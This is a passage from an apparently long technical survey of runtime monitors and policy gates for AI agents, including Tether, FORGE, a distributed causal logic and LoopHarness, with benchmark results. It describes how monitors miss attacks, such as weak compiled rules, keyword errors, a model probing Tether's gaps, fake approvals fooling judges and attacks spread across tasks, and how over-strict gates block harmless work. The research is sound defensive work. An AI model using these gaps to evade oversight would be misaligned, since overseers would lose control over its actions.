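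With the corrected rules, the share of the agent's data-changing calls that were invalid fell from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct calls. Some of the remaining errors may not come from the rules, because a language model extracted the values for each check from the conversation, and Z3 can't detect when the model gets a value wrong, such as a booking date.

Rules can also be too strict. In NOMOS, a model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could get past it. Yu and colleagues found that 37% of the rules extracted from an airline policy and 13% of those from a retail policy had structural defects of this kind, such as reading an argument the tool doesn't have. A short program that compares each rule with the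 list of tools can find these defects without a solver or a language model.

Other rules are well formed but block ordinary work. To find these, Yu and colleagues replay recorded sessions in which an agent without a gate completed its task. One rule would have blocked 95.9% of the calls it governed in those sessions. The replay checks for blocked work, so it can't find rules that are too loose. In a later test on travel tasks, an attack got through by creating a calendar entry because the compiled rule was weaker than the sentence it came from.

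Several projects also have a model generate the tests. Zwerdling and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, compile company policies into code that runs before each tool call. According to Yu and colleagues, this system rewrites the code until it passes tests based on a model's examples of compliance and violation. In MENTOR, one model translates the manual, another invents and labels test traces, and a third settles their disagreements. *interwhen* (2026) has a model write a specification and then a checker, with a Lean proof that the checker matches the specification. As with VeriMon, the proof doesn't cover whether the specification expresses what the policy's author meant. Generated tests can miss the same kind of error, because two models that make the same natural but mistaken assumption about an ambiguous sentence will agree on the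 wrong rule.

Someone who knows what the company wants therefore has to review the result. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a system that generates whole workflows from a policy and has a model supervise them. The paper calls for the policy's owners to review the workflows, which may add restrictions that the policy doesn't contain. A few days of review are reasonable for a manual that governs thousands of sessions. Sapien writes a new policy for every request and runs it without human review, since few users would read Python code before each refund. A mistake in one of its policies affects one task, unlike a mistake in a translated manual, which affects every session until someone notices it.

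## What the trace has to record, 2026

A correct policy is useless if the trace leaves out the events it refers to. R1 needs a record of approvals, and R2 needs amounts and dates. In October 2026, Kekatos and colleagues examined how much of this information existing agent recordings contain. They replayed recorded benchmark sessions through MonPoly, the monitor for MFOTL, without running an agent.

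### Five rules on recorded sessions

The study used five rules of the same form as R1. Each requires approval before one kind of risky action: deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, or changing a device or a configuration. A program sorted tool calls into these kinds by keywords in the tools' names.

| Recordings | Flagged by at least one rule |
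|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, harmless runs of GPT-4o | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC, chains that end in a harmful call | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |

VeriMon and DejaVu also flagged 347 STAC chains, so the choice of monitor made no difference. Used as a gate, however, these rules would have interrupted nearly three in ten harmless runs. The problem was worst in AgentDojo's banking tasks, where the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. In the travel tasks, which involve few payments or messages, they flagged 16.5% of attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs.

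The recordings cause most of this imprecision. In AgentDojo, the user writes one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so the user has no chance to approve anything. Without approvals in the trace, the rule "no payment without approval" forbids every payment, and a list of forbidden keywords would produce the same verdicts. STAC's users write several messages, but they give permission before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 chains. Neither benchmark records when events happened, so researchers can't use either one to test rules with time limits.

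Approvals are not inherently hard to record. In τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark used in the Agent-C tests, the agent must ask before it changes anything, and users write about seven messages per session. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded sessions. But τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many a rule would catch.

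The keywords caused errors too. To catch acknowledgements, an early version treated any tool with "ack" in its name as an approval. "Slack" also contains "ack", so 595 calls that added or removed Slack users counted as approvals and kept the rules from flagging anything for the rest of each run. After the researchers corrected this, detection in the Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%. A gate with the same mistake would have let through the attacks that went undetected, even if its formula and monitor were correct.

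### Rules that use the data

The recordings do contain some useful history, such as the names and account numbers that earlier tool calls returned. Kekatos and colleagues used these to replace the general rule about money with a narrower one:

G ∀p (transfer(p) → once known_payee(p))

The agent may transfer money only to a payee p who already appears in the account data. A similar rule for email permits only recipients who appear in the user's directory or calendar. The table compares each narrow rule with the general rule it replaces, so its banking figures are lower than those for all five rules together:

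| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, any transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking, transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Workspace, any export | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Workspace, email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The payee rule nearly halved the false alarms and missed few additional attacks. There were only 25 harmless banking runs, but recordings from other models show the same pattern. The rule still flags a first payment to a genuine new supplier, which needs an approval that the trace doesn't contain.

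An attacker can falsify the origin of data in a trace. Kekatos and colleagues prevented this in the case they tested by accepting data only from a lookup that the agent had actually made.

They propose that future recordings include twelve fields for every event:

| Fields | Use |
|---|---|
| timestamp, session | time limits, and limits within one session |
| actor, tool, action | who did what, and by which means |
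| object, recipient | which file or invoice, and who receives it |
| source, trust domain | where data came from, and how far to trust it |
| approval identifier | which approval a payment relies on |
| state before, state after | what the action changed |

The software that runs an agent has all this information when it calls a tool, so recording it adds little overhead. The fields don't include a call's other arguments, so enforcing R2 would also require recording the amount of each payment. An approval field stays empty if the agent never pauses to ask anyone, so companies that want to enforce R1 have to design the conversation to include that request, as well as design the log.

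Even complete records would not help with every kind of harm. In R-Judge, the danger often lies in the text, such as unsafe advice or a breach of privacy. The five rules flagged only 23.6% of its unsafe records, and they also flagged 16.3% of the safe ones.

### One command, many actions

A log of every tool call can omit most of what an agent does. Coding agents usually have a tool that runs shell commands, and one call to it can start a Python script that reads a hundred files and contacts a server. The trace then contains only the text of the command, which is often not enough to predict these effects in time to prevent them.

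Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, get around this by trying out each command in a disposable copy of the file system:

1. The command reads the real files, but everything it writes goes into a temporary layer on top of them.
2. Tether records the command's system calls, the requests by which a program asks the operating system to open a file, start a process or use the network. A local proxy holds every outgoing network request.
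3. Tether translates the system calls into a sequence of abstract actions. There are 11 kinds, including read, write, copy, delete and upload.
4. A monitor written in Lean checks the sequence against the policy. If the policy permits every action, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

Ray's gates have to allow or block an action before it takes effect because they can't undo it. Tether can postpone that decision for file changes because it can undo them by discarding the temporary layer. But the proxy forwards a network request as soon as the policy permits all the actions so far, and Tether can't recall the request if the same command later does something forbidden.

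The policies rely on labels instead of temporal operators. Every file has a label, such as public, internal, sensitive or secret, and so does the agent's context, meaning the text that the model has read. The abstract actions update these labels:

- **Read:** the context's label rises to the file's label if that is higher.
- **Write from the context:** the file's label rises to the context's label if that is higher.
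- **Copy:** the new file takes on the label of the original, and the context's label doesn't change.
- **Upload:** no label changes, but the policy can check the file's label first.

In the paper's main example, an agent may upload public files to an outside site but not the company's inventory, which is sensitive:

| Command | Abstract action | Label of the report afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
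| upload the report | upload | public | allowed |
| copy the inventory over the report | copy | sensitive | allowed |
| upload the report | upload | sensitive | refused |

The first and third commands are identical. Like the bits in Havelund and Roşu's monitors, the labels summarize the part of the history that the policy needs. They follow data through any number of copies, while rules over a log of events, such as Dogwood's, can trace it only through a fixed number, as Sistla and colleagues point out. Copying also doesn't change the context's label, so an office assistant that backs up the salary file could still write to a supplier afterwards, which the rule against sending anything out after opening a confidential file would forbid.

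System calls don't show what a program does with the data it reads. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data moved from the first to the second. This causes some false alarms but avoids missing a real transfer.

### What Tether's proof assumes

Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that adding a permissive rule never overrides a prohibition, that the order of the rules doesn't matter, and that a refused action leaves the labels unchanged. They also proved seven statements about the 24-rule policy in their experiments that hold for action sequences of any length, including that secret data never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start, and that the agent can't gain administrator rights once it has read sensitive or untrusted data. A language model helped write these proofs, and Lean checked them.

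The proofs concern abstract actions. They apply to a real computer only if Tether translates system calls correctly and the operating system, tracing software, temporary file layer and proxy work as intended. To test the translation, the researchers generated random chains of file operations with known results, carried them out through many shell mechanisms, and compared the labels and verdicts. They also had a Gemini model try to get around the monitor. Its success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of the software as the researchers fixed the gaps it found. One gap involved hard links, which are additional names for the same file.

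The main evaluation replayed recorded sessions from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest for system administration and LinuxArena for software engineering. For comparison, the researchers ran Auto Mode, a language-model judge from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, with its default rules and with Tether's policy:

| Safeguard | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked | LinuxArena: attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
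|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 86.9% | 35.3% | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode, Tether's policy | 82.4% | 14.7% | 98.6% | 1.7% |

Tether blocked all 344 attacks, including some inside scripts that neither version of Auto Mode detected. Of its 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files. Another 17 came from commands such as a search through the whole disk, which opens secret files incidentally.

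The 100% covers only sessions in which every action runs in the foreground and has a counterpart among the abstract actions. According to Sistla and colleagues, 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest sessions and 22.1% of LinuxArena sessions would require a judge that evaluates content, for example because an agent adds malicious code to a file it is allowed to edit. The model also excludes background processes and databases. A stricter policy can ban them, but many legitimate tasks need them. The researchers refined their policy by testing successive versions on benchmark recordings, so it may perform worse on unfamiliar attacks.

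Tether has the same theoretical limits as other monitors of single traces. It can't enforce R4 or guarantee noninterference, which is a hyperproperty. It also doesn't yet count actions or add up amounts, so it would need an extension for R2.

### Following data through the history

Tether tracks data between files, but much of an office assistant's data moves through messages and tool results. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system that records these movements in a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, and edges connect each node to every later event that may depend on it.

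The policies are in Datalog, a database language in which a rule derives new facts from known ones. With three rules, a company could write R5 as:

```
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first rule marks confidential input, such as the contents of the salary file. The second passes the mark to every event that depends on a marked one, through any number of steps. The third blocks any marked message to an outsider. A paraphrase of the salary file has the mark even if it shares no words with the original, because the rules follow dependencies and never compare texts. On a finite graph, evaluation always ends with a definite answer.

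The result depends on how precisely FORGE can draw the edges. FORGE can't observe which parts of the prompt a model has used, so it treats everything the model writes as dependent on the whole prompt. If an assistant opens the salary file at step 3 and the file is still in the prompt at step 9, even an email about a delivery date has the mark, and FORGE blocks it. For a single assistant, these rules are hardly more permissive than a ban on sending anything after reading the file. They help more if a company divides the work so that one agent handles payroll and another writes to suppliers. FORGE would then block the second agent only if something from payroll had reached it.

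The paper's rule is more permissive than R5. It blocks an external message only if the message depends on both confidential data and untrusted text, such as a document from a vendor. This prevents hidden instructions in such text from causing a leak, but it doesn't stop an assistant from sending out salaries by mistake.

Like other gates, FORGE depends on complete coverage and an accurate record. Its guarantee doesn't apply when an agent writes directly to a network connection that FORGE doesn't cover. In a small test with GPT-4.1-mini, a prompt that warned against leaks didn't stop any of the five attacks, while FORGE stopped them all. The agent completed the harmless version of the task every time.

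A larger test on AgentDojo compared two policies for FORGE. The strict one forbids any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text, and also restricts where confidential data may go. The other checks whether the user asked for each action and whether its target comes from an acceptable source. In all four settings, AgentDojo repeated the user's request to the agent, GPT-4o, after each batch of tool results:

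| Safeguard | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| List of tools chosen for each task | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, strict policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE, checks on each action | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The two FORGE policies were about equally secure, but checking each action's source let the agent do nearly twice as much useful work as a blanket rule about what it had read. With source checking, the agent still completed about a quarter fewer harmless tasks than without the gate. AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even when FORGE blocked the harmful call. Excluding those cases, the attack success rates were 0.3% and 0.2%, and the remaining successes involved the agent's final reply, which did not pass through the gate.

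FORGE can also enforce rules like R1 across agents. In MALADE, a system of several agents that assess drug side effects, an agent needed a supervisor's approval before it could consult a government database of drug labels. The agents made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were correct in both settings. The extra requests for approval raised the average time from 59 to 67 seconds.

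Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so a policy author who wants approvals to expire has to handle timestamps explicitly. Palumbo and colleagues suggest adding operators like those of MFOTL.

### Histories split among several agents

FORGE collects the events of all agents in one place. When agents run on separate machines and communicate by message, there may be no such place, and each agent has only the information that has reached it so far.

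*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example from software development. One agent tests a proposed change to a program, a second checks it for security problems, and a third, the committer, decides whether to merge it. The tester reports that the change has passed, then finds a failure in a further test and sends a correction, but the committer merges the change before the correction arrives. A log ordered by sending time would show the failure before the merge, so a monitor reading it would block the merge. The committer can't block the merge on that basis because it hasn't received the correction.

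Bollig's logic therefore evaluates a rule on an event's *causal past*, which contains only those earlier events that could have influenced it through a chain of messages. It has the past operators "previous" and "since", together with a new operator, @. The formula @A(p) means that p holds at the latest event of agent A that is visible from here. The committer's rule about tests is:

@Tester((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)

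As far as the committer can tell, the tests have passed, and since then the tester has not found a failure or started on another version. A second condition, @Tester.candidate = candidate, ensures the result is for the version now up for merging. Without it, the committer could merge an untested version because an older one had passed, much as one approval could permit every payment in the simplest version of R1.

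Each agent evaluates its own rules with the help of a *vector clock*, a list that records how many events of every agent it has learned of:

1. Along with the clock, the agent stores the latest known value of each part of the formulas and of the variables they mention.
2. It attaches the clock and these values to every message it sends.
3. An agent that receives a message compares the two clocks. Wherever the sender's count for some agent is higher, it copies the sender's values for that agent.
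4. It then adds 1 to its own count and updates its own formulas, using the same step-by-step method as Havelund and Roşu.

If an old message arrives after a newer one, its counts are no higher, so it can't overwrite more recent information. Bollig proves, with a check in Lean, that each formula's computed value always matches its definition. For the code-review rule, the monitor needed less than a tenth of a millisecond per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test, increasing the number of agents from 2 to 32 raised the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes.

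These rules are easy to get slightly wrong. Bollig asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra three times to write a workflow whose rule needed "since" inside the @ operator. In one run, it first put "since" outside, which applied the condition to the wrong agent's history. The tests it had written exposed the mistake, and all three final versions were correct.

The logic guarantees that an agent acts consistently with the information it has received, but some rules require more. Under R3, an assistant that hasn't yet received notice of a revocation could still send an email. R2 has a similar problem if two agents share a daily cap of €1,000. Suppose they have spent €600 together and each now proposes a €300 payment. Either payment alone would stay under the cap, but both would bring the total to €1,200. A company can avoid this by sending all payments through one gate or by giving each agent a fixed part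 of the cap.

### Histories that outlast a run

Some agents work unattended for long periods, finding and completing one task after another and saving notes for later. Most safeguards start afresh with each task, as AWS's temporal policies do with each session. Wu, Jia and colleagues argue in *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) that this makes even a good safeguard unreliable over time. If a safeguard has an independent 5% chance of failing in each attacked task, it is more likely than not to fail at least once in 14 such tasks.

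Wu and colleagues prove that even a highly capable monitor can't always distinguish an attack spread over several tasks from harmless activity. If everything the monitor observes has exactly the same probabilities as in some harmless series of tasks, it detects the attack exactly as often as it raises a false alarm on the harmless series. To do better, it needs evidence from outside these observations, such as a list of requests rejected in earlier tasks. The condition is hard to meet, because the monitor may see traces of the earlier tasks when the agent reads its notes.

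One remedy is to carry a risk score from task to task and let it fade. After each task, the new score is the larger of the risk observed in that task and the old score multiplied by a factor below 1. With a factor of 0.7, a score of 0.8 falls to 0.56 after one harmless task and to 0.39 after two. If the gate blocks risky actions at scores of 0.5 and above, it stops blocking them after two harmless tasks, no matter how long the agent keeps working.

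Wu and colleagues' system, LoopHarness, stops the score from fading once a program has established that the agent or its inputs broke one of a fixed set of rules, for example by reusing an authorization that had become invalid. They compared three ways of handling the score in tests where a risky action followed a warning sign after one, two or four harmless tasks. The table shows how often the attack succeeded:

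| Risk score | One task later | Two tasks later | Four tasks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset after every task | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Fades by 30% per task | 0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Stops fading after a rule violation | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LoopHarness also keeps a protected log of the agent's notes, a list of rejected requests, and a count of suspicious irreversible actions, which stops the agent when it reaches a budget B. Let m be the largest number of irreversible actions in one round of work, and let δ be the lowest probability with which a judge catches an unauthorized action that the fixed rules miss. The expected number of unauthorized irreversible actions is then at most

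B + m − 1 + m/δ,

however long the agent runs. With B = 3, m = 2 and δ = 0.5, the limit is 8.

The first part, B + m − 1, covers violations that the fixed rules detect. It holds even if the judge cooperates with the attacker, provided that every irreversible action passes through the gate and nobody can lower the count. The last part, m/δ, holds only if the judge catches at least a fraction δ of the remaining violations in every round, whatever the attacker has learned by then. A false claim of approval deceived many judges in Ray's tests, which suggests that this minimum is hard to establish.

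In 1,000 simulated attacks on long-running agents, LoopHarness reduced the success rate to 0.1%, compared with 88.4% to 97.6% for five baseline configurations. It completed 96.9% of the corresponding harmless tasks. The researchers designed each of the five kinds of attack to break a rule that a particular part of LoopHarness checks, and removing that part raised that attack's success rate to at least 96%. The results show that these checks depend on state that survives from one task to the next, but they provide little evidence about attacks that break none of the five rules.

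A score that never fades also hinders harmless work. In tests run after the score had stopped fading, LoopHarness did not complete any harmless series of tasks in full. The researchers recommend letting an authorized person clear a specific restriction with a signature that the gate can check. The clearance would be another event in the trace, like *restore* in R3, and the gate would block risky actions only if no clearance had followed the latest violation.
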